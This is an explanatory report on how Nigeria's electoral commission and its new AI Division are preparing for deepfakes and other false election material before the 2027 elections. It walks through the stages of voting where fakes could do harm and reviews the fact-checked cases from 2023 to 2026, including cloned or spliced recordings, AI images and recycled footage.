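# Nigeria's electoral commission, its AI unit and deepfakes before the 2027 elections

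## How do Nigerian elections work, and where can a fake do damage?

The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) runs Nigeria's federal and state elections. It is a constitutional body with headquarters in Abuja, the capital, and an office in every state. It keeps the voter register, conducts the polls and announces the results, and has a duty to teach the public how elections work. Its chairman is Joash Amupitan, a professor and Senior Advocate of Nigeria (the title for the country's leading barristers). He succeeded Mahmood Yakubu, who was chairman during the last general election in 2023. Amupitan has said that an AI unit inside the commission will help it confront deepfakes and other AI-made disinformation, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *2027 Elections*.

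The next general election takes place on two Saturdays. Nigerians will elect a president and both houses of the National Assembly on 16 January 2027, and state governors and state Houses of Assembly on 6 February. A few states, including Ekiti and Osun, elect their governors at other times, and INEC has used those smaller votes in 2026 to try out its equipment. THISDAY's *INEC Fixes January 16 for Presidential, N’Assembly Elections, Governorship, Assembly February 6* (2026) reported that INEC revised the general election dates after a new Electoral Act, passed in February 2026, changed the legal deadlines.

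The register holds 103.43 million voters, according to figures Amupitan gave in October, published in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). INEC put the 2023 register at 93,469,008. Amupitan expects to deploy about 1.4 million temporary staff at more than 176,000 polling units, or just under 590 registered voters per unit. The share of registered voters aged 18 to 34 has fallen from 39.65 per cent in 2023 to 28.79 per cent now, so the register does not support his description of the 2027 electorate as younger than any before it.

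Turnout among registered voters fell from 53 per cent in 2011 to 26 per cent in 2023, according to Amupitan in *Remarks by the Honourable Chairman, Independent National Electoral Commission*. At the 2023 rate, an average polling unit would count about 150 ballots. So a forged result from one unit could hardly swing a presidential race, and the forger gains mostly if people take it as evidence about all the other units.

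### Kinds of false material

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. An example would be a video in which Amupitan appears to name the winner while officials are still counting. A cloned voice is synthetic speech made from recordings of a particular person to imitate them. An example would be a voice note shared on WhatsApp in which a candidate seems to tell supporters to stay at home.

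A lot of false material needs no AI. A shallowfake is genuine material that someone has made misleading by simple means, such as cutting it, slowing it down or giving it a false caption. For example, if an official miswrites a figure, crosses it out and corrects it in front of everyone, a clip that ends before the correction would appear to show the official defacing a result. A recycled false story is an old claim, photograph or video that someone presents again as if it were new. Someone could post INEC's superseded timetable in January, for instance, and present it as a sudden change of date.

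In a coordinated campaign, many accounts work together to push the same claim while hiding their connection. For example, three hundred accounts might pose as unconnected voters in Kano and all report within the same hour that soldiers have closed the polling units. This would be a coordinated campaign whether they attached a deepfake, an old photograph or nothing, because the term describes how a message spreads.

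### From the queue to the declaration

The Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Electoral Act, 2026* (2026) allows each voter to vote only at their assigned polling unit. INEC must publish the locations and hours at least 14 days ahead, which for the presidential vote means by 2 January. The simplest and most harmful lie at this stage is that a voter's polling unit has moved or that the vote is off. A voter sent to the wrong polling unit may not reach the right one before the poll closes.

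Some people would readily believe such a message. In the Abuja council elections of February 2026, some voters had trouble finding their units even though INEC had sent texts and emails to those affected, as Arise News' *INEC to Issue Revised 2027 Election Timetable Under New Law* reported. A forged text would look much like the real ones. Only 45 per cent of units in the capital had opened by 8:30 a.m. that day, though all were open by 10:00. Until then, many voters would have had reason to believe a rumour that their unit would never open. INEC tells voters to look up their unit on its website and, if need be, to visit it before election day. A false postponement notice is harder for voters to dismiss, because INEC can postpone an election when it expects serious violence or when a disaster makes voting impossible.

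Voters hand over a permanent voter's card at the polling unit. The presiding officer, the official in charge, then checks their fingerprint or face with a device called the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS). The device also records how many people it has accredited, and if there are more ballots in the box than that, the presiding officer must cancel the unit's result. If the device breaks down and no replacement comes, INEC must cancel the poll in that unit. A false claim that the machines have failed across a whole district, and that everyone may as well go home, would therefore build on a real rule. A false claim that officials are letting people vote without the device would do slower damage, but it would also build on a real concern. Samson Itodo, in International IDEA's *Democracy under pressure*, names the bypassing of BVAS as one reason Nigerians have come to distrust results.

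Voters mark their ballots privately and drop them into the box in full view. When the poll closes, the presiding officer counts the ballots by hand, announces the result on the spot and enters it on a paper result sheet, Form EC8A. The officer signs and stamps the sheet, and any party agents present countersign it. *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026), a factsheet by the Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre (PLAC), a Nigerian non-governmental organisation, calls this sheet the primary record of what happened at the unit, which makes it worth forging.

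A forged result sheet has its best chance of deceiving people before INEC uploads the official image, because nobody outside the polling unit can yet compare the two. In the Ekiti governorship election of June 2026, photographs of result sheets were already circulating among observers, parties and voters before INEC began its official upload at about 4:10 p.m., more than two hours after voting had ended in some units, according to NewsTimes' *INEC Begins Uploading Ekiti Results On IReV* (2026). Such photographs are mostly useful, because a party with agents in enough places can use them to check the official totals. An odd-looking sheet that day was not necessarily a forgery, since Yiaga Africa, a civic group that observes elections, found discrepancies between the ballot papers, the result sheets and INEC's final list of candidates.

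Once the result sheet is signed, the presiding officer photographs it with the BVAS device and sends the image to the INEC Result Viewing portal (IReV), where anyone can look at it. Vanguard's *FCT polls* (2026) reports INEC's explanation that the upload comes only after voting, the hand count and the signing. A "result sheet" that appears online while its polling unit is still voting is therefore false, and voters can tell this without any software. INEC recently added a second step in which the officer also types each party's score into the device, which checks the figures before sending them.

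Uploads now mostly work. Amupitan put the success rate above 98 per cent in recent elections, allAfrica reported in August. In a general election, a two per cent shortfall would still leave some 3,500 polling units without an image, and each gap could be mistaken for a result that somebody is hiding. Delays have the same effect while they last. During the Osun governorship election in August, uploads stalled at 8:48 p.m. with 3,292 results on the portal and 471 outstanding, and resumed at about 11:50 p.m., according to observers whose findings The Guardian Nigeria carried. They asked INEC to explain the interruption. A gap like that, when the count is nearly complete and many people are checking the portal, is a very good opportunity to circulate a doctored screenshot.

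The paper sheets meanwhile travel under guard to the first collation centre. Collation means adding up the results level by level. In a presidential election, it moves from the ward to the local government area, then the state, then the national centre. At each level, the collation officer must check the totals against the accreditation figures and the results sent directly from the polling units. According to Business Today, Amupitan told his state commissioners that the greatest threat to the process lies in collation rather than voting. PLAC says the checks depend on the competence and honesty of the officers who carry them out, and that different officers may apply them unevenly.

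A cloned voice would probably do more harm during collation than at any other stage before the declaration. A crowd watches the count at a polling unit, many of them with phones, but a conversation between a collation officer and a party boss has no witnesses. If a fake recording emerged of the officer agreeing to change the figures, the officer could do little except deny it. The allegation would also be serious, since an officer who knowingly collates a false result faces at least ten years in prison.

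The last step is the declaration. In a presidential election, the INEC chairman, Amupitan, is the returning officer, who has the legal power to declare the winner. His many public speeches give forgers ample recordings of his face and voice. A fake declaration in the hours before the real one could bring one side into the streets to celebrate and the other to protest. INEC's correction would then have to reach people who believed they had already watched the chairman declare the result. Voters can check the result on INEC's website, where the commission must post the candidates' scores and the winner's name.

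A concession has no standing in Nigerian electoral law, so a fake one would not change any votes or stop the count. It could still persuade a losing party's agents to leave the collation centres before collation ends. Fakes could also do damage in the week after a result is declared, because INEC may review a result within seven days if an official declared it under duress. A fabricated clip of a returning officer under threat would be meant to trigger such a review. The clip should not succeed by itself, because the commission can act only on a report from its own officials, but it could convince many people that they were owed a review.

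### The uploads that failed in 2023

INEC introduced BVAS and IReV to close an old gap by letting citizens see polling-unit results before anyone could alter them on the way to collation, as Amupitan explained in a speech covered by Arise News' *2027 Polls*. *Improvements in Election Results Management in Nigeria* (Yakubu, 2023) presented both as advances shortly before that year's vote, but the presidential results then failed to upload. Arizona State University's *Country Profile* attributes the failure to a configuration error in the systems behind the IReV portal, which also became slow and unstable. This case study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, relies mainly on interviews with INEC's own experts, so its explanation is close to INEC's own account.

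A configuration error involves no fraud, but the missing images were the evidence that could have shown this on election night. *A Review of the Legal Framework Governing Electoral Processes and Technological Integration* (Ibrahim and Yahaya, 2026) recounts how allegations of manipulation spread and lawsuits followed. The courts found in INEC's favour, but this did not help its reputation. According to a summary by the law firm OAL, the Supreme Court treated IReV, under the law of the time, as a portal for viewing results with no legal role in collating them, and the failure to upload did not void the election. Voters who had believed INEC's promises about the portal learned that such assurances had no evidential value. PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Result* (2026) describes a gap between what INEC had promised voters and what it was prepared to defend in law, and holds that this weakened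 public trust.

It is hard to say how much the portal's failure weakened trust. It cannot have caused the low turnout of 2023, because voters had stayed at home before the portal failed, although people often mention the two together. Itodo, giving his opinion as a commentator, attributes the belief that votes make no difference to a longer list of grievances, including conflicting results from the same polling units, some of them on IReV itself. Amupitan has acknowledged that technology can become a source of public doubt when it underperforms.

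This history will make it easier to deceive voters in January. A forged result sheet or a faked recording of a collation officer would confirm what many Nigerians already suspect, and people seldom check stories they expect to hear. The new Electoral Act requires presiding officers to upload their results, but where the network fails, the signed paper sheet still determines the result. If a result is missing from the portal, it may therefore have been stolen, or it may come from a village with no signal. A voter checking the portal from Lagos on election night won't be able to tell which.

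## What did INEC announce in November 2026, and what is the unit?

On 25 November 2026, INEC told the Nigeria Election Risks and Readiness Summit in Abuja that it had set up an AI Division to tackle misinformation and digitally manipulated content before the 2027 elections. The Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), a Nigerian organisation that runs the fact-checking project DUBAWA, hosted the summit. Amupitan's chief press secretary, Adedayo Oketola, spoke for him.

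Oketola said that INEC was strengthening its capacity to detect and respond to deepfakes, cloned voices and fabricated videos, according to the report allAfrica carried. He warned that such material could weaken confidence in the election, keep voters at home and set off panic or communal violence, particularly when coordinated campaigns spread it. He said INEC was also working more closely with newsrooms, fact-checkers and civil society groups. Much of the speech dealt with other preparations, such as new BVAS devices and the recruitment of temporary staff. There is no mention in the report of a detection tool, a budget or any example of a fake that the Division had caught.

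INEC had approved the Division eighteen months before the November 2026 announcement, on 22 May 2025, when Yakubu was still chairman. Amupitan told newspaper editors about it in September 2026, and on 6 October Oyeyemi (2026), in the article *2027*, reported its creation under a headline about deepfakes and electoral fraud. Mariya Shuaibu Suleiman (2026) then presented the Division as new in a November article for the newspaper Premium Times, *INEC sets up AI unit to combat election misinformation*.

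According to the report, INEC's election risk tool would guide security deployments in the upcoming Osun governorship election, but Osun had already voted in August. Some of the speech may have been written before that vote, or the reporter could equally have made a mistake.

### The mandate of May 2025

INEC's commissioners approved the Division at their weekly meeting. Sam Olumekun, the commissioner responsible for information and voter education, announced it the same day in a statement that Arise TV's *2027* (2025) published in full. Oloniruha's *INEC creates AI division to harness elections* reported the same decision for the News Agency of Nigeria.

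Olumekun mentioned fake news and manipulated content once, as one reason INEC had been attending AI conferences with other African election bodies, and did not mention deepfakes or cloned voices. He hoped AI would help INEC base decisions on data, detect risks, automate services for voters, and use mapping to distribute materials and allocate polling units. The Division's tasks were to coordinate INEC's investments in technology and to improve decision-making, risk management and voter engagement. It would also make elections more credible through "predictive analytics, automation and intelligent safeguards", a vague phrase.

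Still, INEC told the Division to reduce AI's negative impact on elections, so it could have put the Division to work on deepfakes without a new mandate. Arise TV interpreted the decision that way from the start, and its headline described a department that would "check false narratives".

The ICT Department seems to have thought of AI mainly as an administrative aid. In slides for a Nigeria Computer Society summit, *AI for Electoral Integrity & E-Governance*, its director, Lawrence Bayode (2025), proposed using AI to find duplicate registrations, verify voters' identities, spot anomalies in results and predict trouble. The slides have one bullet point on "Potential misuse of AI" and none on detecting deepfakes. The title slide is dated 14 April 2025, but the slides went online in April 2026, so the year may be a typing error. If the correct year is 2026, the omission is more surprising, because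 the Division had by then existed for almost eleven months.

By late 2026, INEC was talking about the Division mostly in connection with fakes. It has not published any decision changing the Division's mandate, and Amupitan has not dropped the older purposes. On 2 November he recommended AI for voter registration, logistics and data analysis before warning about cloned voices, allAfrica reported, and he said that AI "is not an enemy of democracy". The emphasis on fakes may depend partly on the audience. He spoke to editors in September, at a summit run by an organisation of journalists and fact-checkers in November, and to crime reporters in early December. All three groups deal with false stories in their work and have little to do with allocating polling units.

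### A policy and two workshops

INEC's first detailed rules for AI came four months after the approval, in its *Policy on Election Technology Acquisition and Deployment* (2025), which took effect on 25 September 2025 and also covers ordinary software and hardware. Before a national rollout, INEC must test a new technology in a real electoral setting, and the commission must approve a written report on the pilot. INEC must own the technology, including the source code, and keep its data on its own infrastructure unless the commission approves a cloud service.

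A separate section on AI requires human checks on automated decisions and periodic audits for bias. It also requires rigorous testing of AI systems for voter accreditation, election monitoring and result collation. The policy has no rules specifically for detecting false content and does not mention the AI Division.

These rules make it awkward to buy a deepfake detector late. The Ekiti and Osun governorship elections were obvious opportunities for a pilot, but INEC has published no report of one. INEC could still rent a detector, because the policy allows licensed software from outside suppliers. If the detector ran on the supplier's servers, the commission would have to approve this and, on a strict reading of the rules, pilot the detector in an election first.

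INEC's next recorded step was a two-day technical workshop in Abuja with the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), an organisation that advises election authorities. Idakwo (2026) covered the opening for the newspaper Leadership in *Kano REC Urges Responsible AI Deployment To Strengthen Electoral Integrity*, which the newspaper's website listed as four months old on 5 June 2026. The workshop therefore took place in about February 2026, or possibly late January.

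Abdu Abdussamadu Zango, INEC's resident commissioner for Kano State, told the workshop that people had misused digital platforms to spread misinformation in 2023 and that AI increased the danger. Lawal Umar, a deputy director who spoke for Bayode, again listed voter registration, logistics, results and fraud detection as administrative uses of AI. The IFES trainers covered uses of AI in elections around the world, the risks of misinformation and principles for responsible use. Idakwo's account does not include any practice in examining suspect recordings.

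On 16 March 2026, INEC held another workshop in Lagos, this time to develop what it called an AI Regulatory Framework for its own use of AI. In *2027 Polls and AI-mediated Threats*, the commentator Jide Ololajulo (2026) welcomed the effort but thought INEC should pay more attention to how other people would use AI against it. He asked how INEC would answer a viral falsehood in real time on election day, and wrote that without a plan it might need another workshop for its ICT staff.

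### What the Division does and what INEC plans to build

International IDEA's case study, published on the Arizona State University website, gives the fullest description of the Division, though its material dates from early 2026 or before. The Division is one of four in the ICT Department, alongside those for information technology, network communications and management information systems. It advises all of INEC on AI. Departments describe their operational problems to the Division, which writes a proposal for each promising use of AI, covering its purpose, limits and any legal or ethical risks. INEC's committee on information technology and the voter register reviews the proposal, and the full commission must approve it before work begins.

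INEC has also proposed a separate AI Oversight and Ethics Committee, which would include civil society representatives and could receive complaints. The Division, as the case study describes it, is a planning and advisory office. It may also have staff who examine suspect videos, but the case study does not mention any.

The study also describes an AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2027 with four pilot projects, two of which could help counter false stories. The INEC Disinformation Detection Platform would scan social media and news outlets in real time, flag suspicious items, send alerts to fact-checkers and election observers, and show trends to senior officials. AskINEC, a chatbot, would answer voters' questions from approved INEC documents. A voter who received a notice that the election was postponed could ask it whether the date had changed. The first version would work in English, with Hausa,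 Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin to follow. The other two pilots are a logistics planner and a research assistant for INEC staff.

Most of the detection platform's planned features would find suspicious posts and pass them on. None clearly tests whether a voice or face is synthetic, although the "intelligent flagging" might. A scan of social media would also miss a voice note in a private WhatsApp group until somebody posted it in public.

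In May 2026, Bayode presented plans with different names to a meeting of Nigerian regulators in Lagos. The official proceedings, *Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (Alor and Eweje, 2026), list a real-time Election Information Monitoring System, an Election Information Response Framework and an AI-driven Election Information Integrity Platform. INEC has not explained how these relate to the Disinformation Detection Platform in the Roadmap. The monitoring system sounds very much like that platform, and the integrity platform may be another name for it, so it is unclear whether INEC is building one system or three.

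| Planned system | Purpose | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation Detection Platform | Scan social media and news, flag items, alert fact-checkers | In development in early 2026 (Arizona State University) |
| Election Information Monitoring System | Follow election information in real time | Planned in May 2026 (Alor and Eweje) |
| Election Information Response Framework | Guide INEC's response to false information | Planned in May 2026; INEC has published no text |
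| Election Information Integrity Platform | AI-driven; INEC has given no details | Planned in May 2026 (Alor and Eweje) |
| AskINEC | Answer voters' questions from approved documents | Demonstration version in early 2026 (Arizona State University) |

No public source shows any of the first four systems in operation by early December 2026. There is a demonstration of the screen voters would see in AskINEC, but no evidence of a full public launch. Some of these systems may be running without publicity, though AskINEC is very unlikely to be one of them, since voters would need to know about the chatbot to use it.

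At the May meeting, Bayode said that the critical period for an election begins when INEC releases the timetable, and that intensive monitoring starts at the same time. INEC had released its revised timetable in February, so by his definition the critical period had already begun while INEC's monitoring system was still only planned. He said INEC was already working with the National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre, which is under the National Security Adviser, to track false information in real time. NITDA, the government's information technology agency, also runs an election monitoring room.

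### The governance framework and the technology companies

On 24 September 2026, Amupitan told the All Nigeria Editors Conference in Enugu that INEC had established the AI Division and developed an "AI Roadmap and Governance Framework". Innocent (2026, *2027*) listed the framework's principles as human oversight, transparency, accountability, data protection and cybersecurity. The framework is probably the one INEC's staff discussed in Lagos in March, although INEC has not confirmed this.

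Three weeks later, the AI governance framework was still unfinished. At a forum on AI and democracy in Abuja from 14 to 16 October, INEC committed to "finalising" it and to adopting a binding principle of human oversight, according to allAfrica's report on the outcome document. The participants urged INEC to publish the framework. Amupitan most likely had a draft in September and spoke of it as complete. INEC does not appear to have published the framework since, and outsiders know the Roadmap mainly through International IDEA's case study.

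Even a finished framework would do little against deepfakes, because it would govern INEC's own use of AI, for example by preventing software from striking a voter off the register or rejecting a result without a human decision. Amupitan's promise at the October forum that algorithms would never decide the 2027 vote also concerns INEC's own use of AI, and it fits poorly with the "fully AI-enabled elections" envisaged in Bayode's slides. Rules for what INEC should do when a forged declaration starts to spread would belong in the response framework that Bayode announced in May.

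Amupitan also told the editors that INEC had met senior executives of Microsoft and Google to discuss cybersecurity, the protection of cloud systems and "threat mitigation". The first two would help keep attackers out of INEC's computers, but they would not help anyone decide whether a recording of a collation officer is genuine, and a forger can clone a voice without access to INEC's systems. "Threat mitigation" could include work on deepfakes, but there is no record of Amupitan announcing a contract or a detection service from either company. His talks with IFES concerned training and the responsible use of AI.

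Microsoft promised more specifically at the October forum to load INEC's final list of candidates into its systems, to help restrict the creation of misleading synthetic images of them. This could stop some casual forgeries, but not those made with another company's image generator. The promise covers only images of candidates, so it does not protect Amupitan or his returning officers, or guard against cloned voices.

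### What INEC has not disclosed

INEC has not disclosed how many people work in the AI Division, who leads it or what qualifications its staff have. Bayode has been the department's main public speaker on AI. Ololajulo, writing after the Lagos workshop, did not know whether INEC employed any data scientists, and urged it to hire some if it did not. International IDEA reports that INEC wants to expand the Division so that it can build its own systems and depend less on outside suppliers, which suggests that it could not build much itself in early 2026.

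INEC also has not published a budget for the Division. If the money comes from the ICT Department's general funds, there may be no separate figure.

INEC has not named any deepfake detector it uses or a company that supplies one. In Enugu, Amupitan urged news organisations to adopt deepfake detection software and forensic image analysis, but in Innocent's report he does not name a product that INEC had chosen. INEC's policy requires it to follow public procurement law, so a purchase should leave some record.

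INEC follows a policy that the International IDEA study calls "guided transparency", under which it will publish the outcomes of independent tests and explain what its systems do, but withhold technical details that an attacker could exploit. This is a reasonable basis for not naming a detector, because a forger who knew which one INEC used could keep adjusting a fake until it passed. However, it does not explain why INEC withholds the number of staff or the budget, and INEC has not published an independent test of a detection system.

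INEC has published no results from the Division, such as a count of the items it has examined, a list of the fakes it has identified or a measure of how often its judgements are right. BusinessDay reported that when INEC denied that Amupitan had written posts attributed to him on X, Oketola quoted one of the "independent investigators" who had looked into the matter. At least some of INEC's forensic work has therefore come from outside the commission.

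INEC has also had to deal with suspected AI-generated photographs in its own preliminary voter register for Etsako West, in Edo State. Bayode reportedly linked some of them to alleged irregularities by registration officers. Vanguard's account does not mention the AI Division. Checking such photographs seems a natural job for the division, and an easier one than monitoring social media, because INEC holds all the files.

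In December, Amupitan issued more warnings but reported no results. On 2 December, Qosim Suleiman (2026) reported in *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts* that Amupitan had warned that AI tools can clone voices and fabricate videos and documents within seconds. The next day, in Lagos, an INEC official read a speech on his behalf to the Crime Reporters Association of Nigeria. It described fabricated audio about moved polling units and postponed elections, deepfake videos, and websites that publish false election results.

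According to allAfrica's report of the Lagos speech, INEC had removed about 2.4 million invalid or duplicate entries from the old voter register and another 1,608,660 from the latest registration exercise. It had also struck off 873 dead voters and begun disciplinary action against 54 of its own personnel. The report gives no figure for AI-made fakes. The only example of false election material Amupitan named was neis.ng, a website that had circulated fake results of a mock election.

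## Which election fakes have already circulated in Nigeria?

Much false election material had circulated in Nigeria before the false results on neis.ng appeared. Fact-checkers there have documented dozens of cases, from the 2023 presidential election to the 2026 governorship elections in Ekiti and Osun. AI clearly produced some of this material, but much more was old footage, altered images or rumour. In a few cases, people dismissed a recording as a deepfake when it was probably real.

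### The recordings of 2023

On 24 February 2023, the day before the presidential election, a recording spread on Twitter and WhatsApp in which three opposition politicians seemed to be planning to rig the vote. The voices resembled those of Atiku Abubakar, the candidate of the Peoples Democratic Party (PDP), his running mate Ifeanyi Okowa, and Aminu Tambuwal, who directed the campaign. *FACT CHECK* (Shibayan, 2023), an article on the news site TheCable, called the recording a deepfake but described a simpler method, in which someone had cut pieces out of old speeches and joined them together. The conversation was incoherent, the background noise kept changing, and the voice that said "rig" belonged to none of the three men.

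A recording spliced this way is a shallowfake, unless a machine generated some of the speech. A technology expert quoted by Leadership thought a machine had, and pointed to commercial voice-cloning services. The stray word "rig" could be synthetic or another person talking.

TheCable and CDD Fact Check, which belongs to the Centre for Democracy and Development, ran the recording through Deepware, an online detector. CDD reported a score of 97 per cent fake. That score is very weak evidence, because Deepware's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the scanner looks for altered faces in video and does not test voices. The tool may have worked differently in 2023, but the company says it is still developing voice detection. The joins are good evidence that somebody doctored the recording, but nobody has shown that AI was involved.

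A recording of Peter Obi, the Labour Party candidate who came third in 2023, caused a more complicated dispute. On 1 April, five weeks after the vote, the news site Peoples Gazette published what it presented as a phone call in which Obi asked Bishop David Oyedepo, the founder of the Living Faith Church, for help with Christian voters and called the election "a religious war". The Gazette's Twitter post had more than 6.9 million views by noon the next day, according to the news and fact-checking outlet PRNigeria (2023).

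Obi's team disagreed about whether the call was real. According to The ICIR's *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation*, the campaign spokesman Kenneth Okonkwo treated it as a private conversation and defended what Obi had said. Another spokesperson called it doctored, and Obi's media office called it a deepfake. Oyedepo told his congregation that he had never campaigned for anyone, which left open whether he had taken the call.

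PRNigeria judged the call largely factual. It compared the voices with known recordings and reported a match of 93 per cent for Obi and 84 per cent for Oyedepo, but a good clone would also match. PRNigeria confirmed that Obi had been in Onitsha, as he said on the call, but he had announced this on Twitter, so a forger could have known it. Three voice specialists also accepted the recording, but PRNigeria published neither their names nor their analysis. Deepware found no sign of AI, but this is weak evidence, as was its score for the Atiku recording.

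Okonkwo's statement is better evidence than any of these tests, because a campaign spokesman had a strong reason to deny the call if he could. The call was probably genuine. If so, the media office's response is an early Nigerian case of the liar's dividend, the advantage gained by dismissing a genuine recording as a deepfake.

In early March 2023, another audio clip seemed to capture former president Olusegun Obasanjo rejecting the election as stolen and asking allies to organise protests. Olagunju (2023), in *Circulating audio of Obasanjo, Donald Duke was doctored to mislead Nigerians*, judged it doctored, which could mean either that recordings were spliced or that a voice was cloned. One post had 550,800 views, but users had played the audio only about 111,800 times, according to TheCable. About four in five views therefore did not lead to a play, which is a reason to be careful with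 large view counts in other cases.

### DUBAWA's search for political deepfakes

DUBAWA's fact-checkers looked for social media accounts that were experimenting with AI-made political content. Their article, *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections*, is undated, but its latest view counts come from July 2025. They collected posts from X, TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, noted how many people had seen or shared them, and looked at what else the accounts had posted. They also used earlier fact-checks, including some by PRNigeria and TheCable. They did not draw a sample or count the accounts, so the article shows that such accounts exist but not how common they are.

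The most alarming fake was a news broadcast about Yelwata, a town in Benue State where gunmen had killed more than 100 people. The video appeared on 18 June 2025, a few days after the attack. It showed soldiers guarding cattle while a newsreader claimed that the army valued cows over human lives. The accusation was inflammatory because Benue has a history of conflict between farmers and herders. The video spread through Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram before PRNigeria debunked it. DUBAWA describes it as a confirmed deepfake but gives no figure for its reach. The video made no claim about an election, but the same format could also be used for a false report of an attack on a polling unit.

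On 10 July 2025, the day Obi denied ever meeting the late military ruler Sani Abacha, an X account called Sarki posted a picture of the two men having tea. A second account, THE TROJAN BEAST, posted a video made from the picture. The material had about 134,000 views by 18 July. DUBAWA and PRNigeria found that it was AI-generated. A similar image of President Bola Tinubu with Abacha had also circulated.

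Sarki's profile advertises a "Reputation builder and seller", and THE TROJAN BEAST has posted a lot of AI-made material against Obi. DUBAWA considers this a deliberate strategy. But it found no hidden connection between the accounts, so the evidence is equally consistent with a coordinated campaign and with two people who share the same dislikes. Some of Obi's supporters blamed Atiku's followers, also without proof.

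The investigation also covers a TikTok video that showed Tinubu gasping in a hospital bed after former president Muhammadu Buhari died in July 2025, when Tinubu was actually attending Buhari's burial ceremonies. In another clip, he appeared to promise petrol at 100 naira a litre. The post reached 91,200 views. Somebody had put a new voice over footage from February 2023, but DUBAWA does not establish whether AI made the voice.

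Fake videos of Donald Trump reached more people than any of these. One, in which he seemed to announce changes to American immigration policy towards Nigeria, had 871,000 views on X. DUBAWA also discusses AI-made jokes, such as one in which Interpol arrests Tinubu, under shallowfakes, although the technique makes them deepfakes. Few viewers can have mistaken these jokes for news.

Fakes continued to circulate in 2026. In January a video showed Florence Ajimobi, a political figure in Oyo State, making inflammatory remarks about the state's 2027 elections. She denied making them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Targets Nigerian Political Figure Ahead of 2027 Elections* (2026), an entry in its international database of AI incidents. The database also lists the fake audio of President Tinubu from May. It uses AI to summarize news reports, so an entry is not a separate check of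 the recording.

### The votes in Ekiti and Osun

The two governorship elections of 2026 give a better picture of an ordinary election week, because fact-checkers examined claims of every kind. The Nigerian Fact-Checkers' Coalition, which includes DUBAWA, published eight checks for Ekiti's 20 June election and 21 for Osun's 15 August election.

Before the Ekiti vote, INEC warned journalists about fake results and manipulated videos (Arise News, *INEC Warns Against Fake News, Says Ekiti Poll Key To 2027 Election*). The coalition found neither among its eight Ekiti claims, but it did find one AI-made picture, which a Facebook user had posted as proof of a huge turnout in Ado-Ekiti, the state capital. Two detectors rated the picture 99 and 97 per cent likely to be AI-generated, and a reverse image search found no source for it online (DUBAWA, *LIVE CHECKS*, 2026). On the same day, CDD Fact Check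 examined an AI-generated image on X of a dense queue, captioned as Ekiti people waiting to sell their votes. The two may be the same image with different captions.

The other misleading pictures in Ekiti were real but taken out of context. DUBAWA's *PRE-ELECTION FACT-CHECK* (2026) traced a photograph of "Ekiti residents" collecting food from politicians to an event in Oyo State eleven days before the vote. A headline shared on WhatsApp about a court overruling the Supreme Court came from a 2019 newspaper story about the site of a local council's headquarters. Photographs of sachets of gin, supposedly for buying votes, showed campaign material from a 2025 by-election in Ibadan. A fake press statement in which the PDP's candidate backed a rival also circulated on Facebook. NDR's *Ekiti PDP Governorship Candidate, Oluyede, Did Not Endorse Accord Candidate, Falegan* found no evidence for it.

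DUBAWA's *#OsunDecides2026* (2026) lists the coalition's election-day checks in Osun, which include one probable AI fake, a set of pictures of Trump observing the vote in the town of Ede. A detector gave a 100 per cent probability that the images were computer-generated or digitally modified, but that category covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Probably more usefully, the coalition also checked the White House's X account, which showed Trump at engagements in the United States.

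Several of the Osun claims were about results. An X user announced that Bola Oyebamiji, the candidate of the ruling All Progressives Congress (APC), had won, when only 60 per cent of the result sheets were on IReV. Oyebamiji lost to the incumbent, Ademola Adeleke of the Accord Party. Another user claimed that INEC had recorded zero votes for Accord at a polling unit in Ila where the party had won 160. An official had made an error and corrected it on the spot, and the video posted as proof included the explanation. IReV showed the correct figure.

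A more serious case emerged after the vote. CDD Fact Check's *Has the Viral Result of Polls in Osun Governorship Election Been Manipulated?* (2026) examined an image of a result sheet that had discrepancies in the parties' votes. The sheet was from a polling unit in Osogbo, the state capital, and one post showing a version of it drew more than 125,000 likes, shares and other engagements. CDD compared the image with the original on IReV and concluded that someone had manipulated the image. Any photo editor could have made the changes, and CDD reported no sign of AI.

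All three of the coalition's checks from the following day involved old material. DUBAWA found that a photograph of a former Kano governor "arriving in Osun" dated from March 2023, and that a video of Adeleke celebrating came from his 2022 victory. A TikTok user had also posted a clip of a returning officer declaring Adeleke the winner. Adeleke had indeed won again, but the clip was also from 2022. In January, someone could similarly reuse footage of INEC declaring Tinubu the winner in 2023, although alert viewers would notice that it shows Yakubu, the former chairman.

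People also made false claims about what was AI-generated. Shortly before the Osun vote, a video showed the APC senator Francis Fadahunsi inciting a crowd against Accord members, and some users called it AI-generated. CDD Fact Check (2026) listed that claim as false. On election day, the APC accused Accord supporters of circulating AI-generated results. Peoples Gazette's *Accord Party, Adeleke’s supporters circulating AI-generated governorship results* (2026) attributed the accusation to the party, but OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Election Results Cause Misinformation in Osun State* (2026), an entry in the incident database, then presented it as fact. The coalition's 21 checks include no AI-generated results.

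In an earlier recording, Oyebamiji was accused of working with INEC officials to register his supporters in bulk. TVC News reported that his team called the recording fake, but nobody seems to have tested it, and a denial from the accused party is weak evidence.

Some suspicious items turned out to be genuine. After the Abuja council elections in February, people shared a result of 1,219 votes for one party at a polling unit with 345 registered voters. The figure was in the actual results, and INEC said a presiding officer had entered the score incorrectly. Although INEC was explaining its own mistake, the explanation is plausible because a forger would be unlikely to choose such an obviously impossible number.

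### The mock results on neis.ng

On Saturday 28 November 2026, INEC tested its equipment in a mock election at two polling units in every ward. The website neis.ng, which belongs to a group calling itself the Nigeria Election Intelligence System, then displayed presidential results. It gave Obi 5,775,102 votes, Tinubu 5,612,075 and Atiku 5,471,831 (Nwafor, 2026, *Obi 5.77m, Tinubu 5.61m, Atiku 5.47m*). INEC disowned the site the next day. According to allAfrica, Oketola explained that the dummy ballots carried invented names, so no real candidate could have led.

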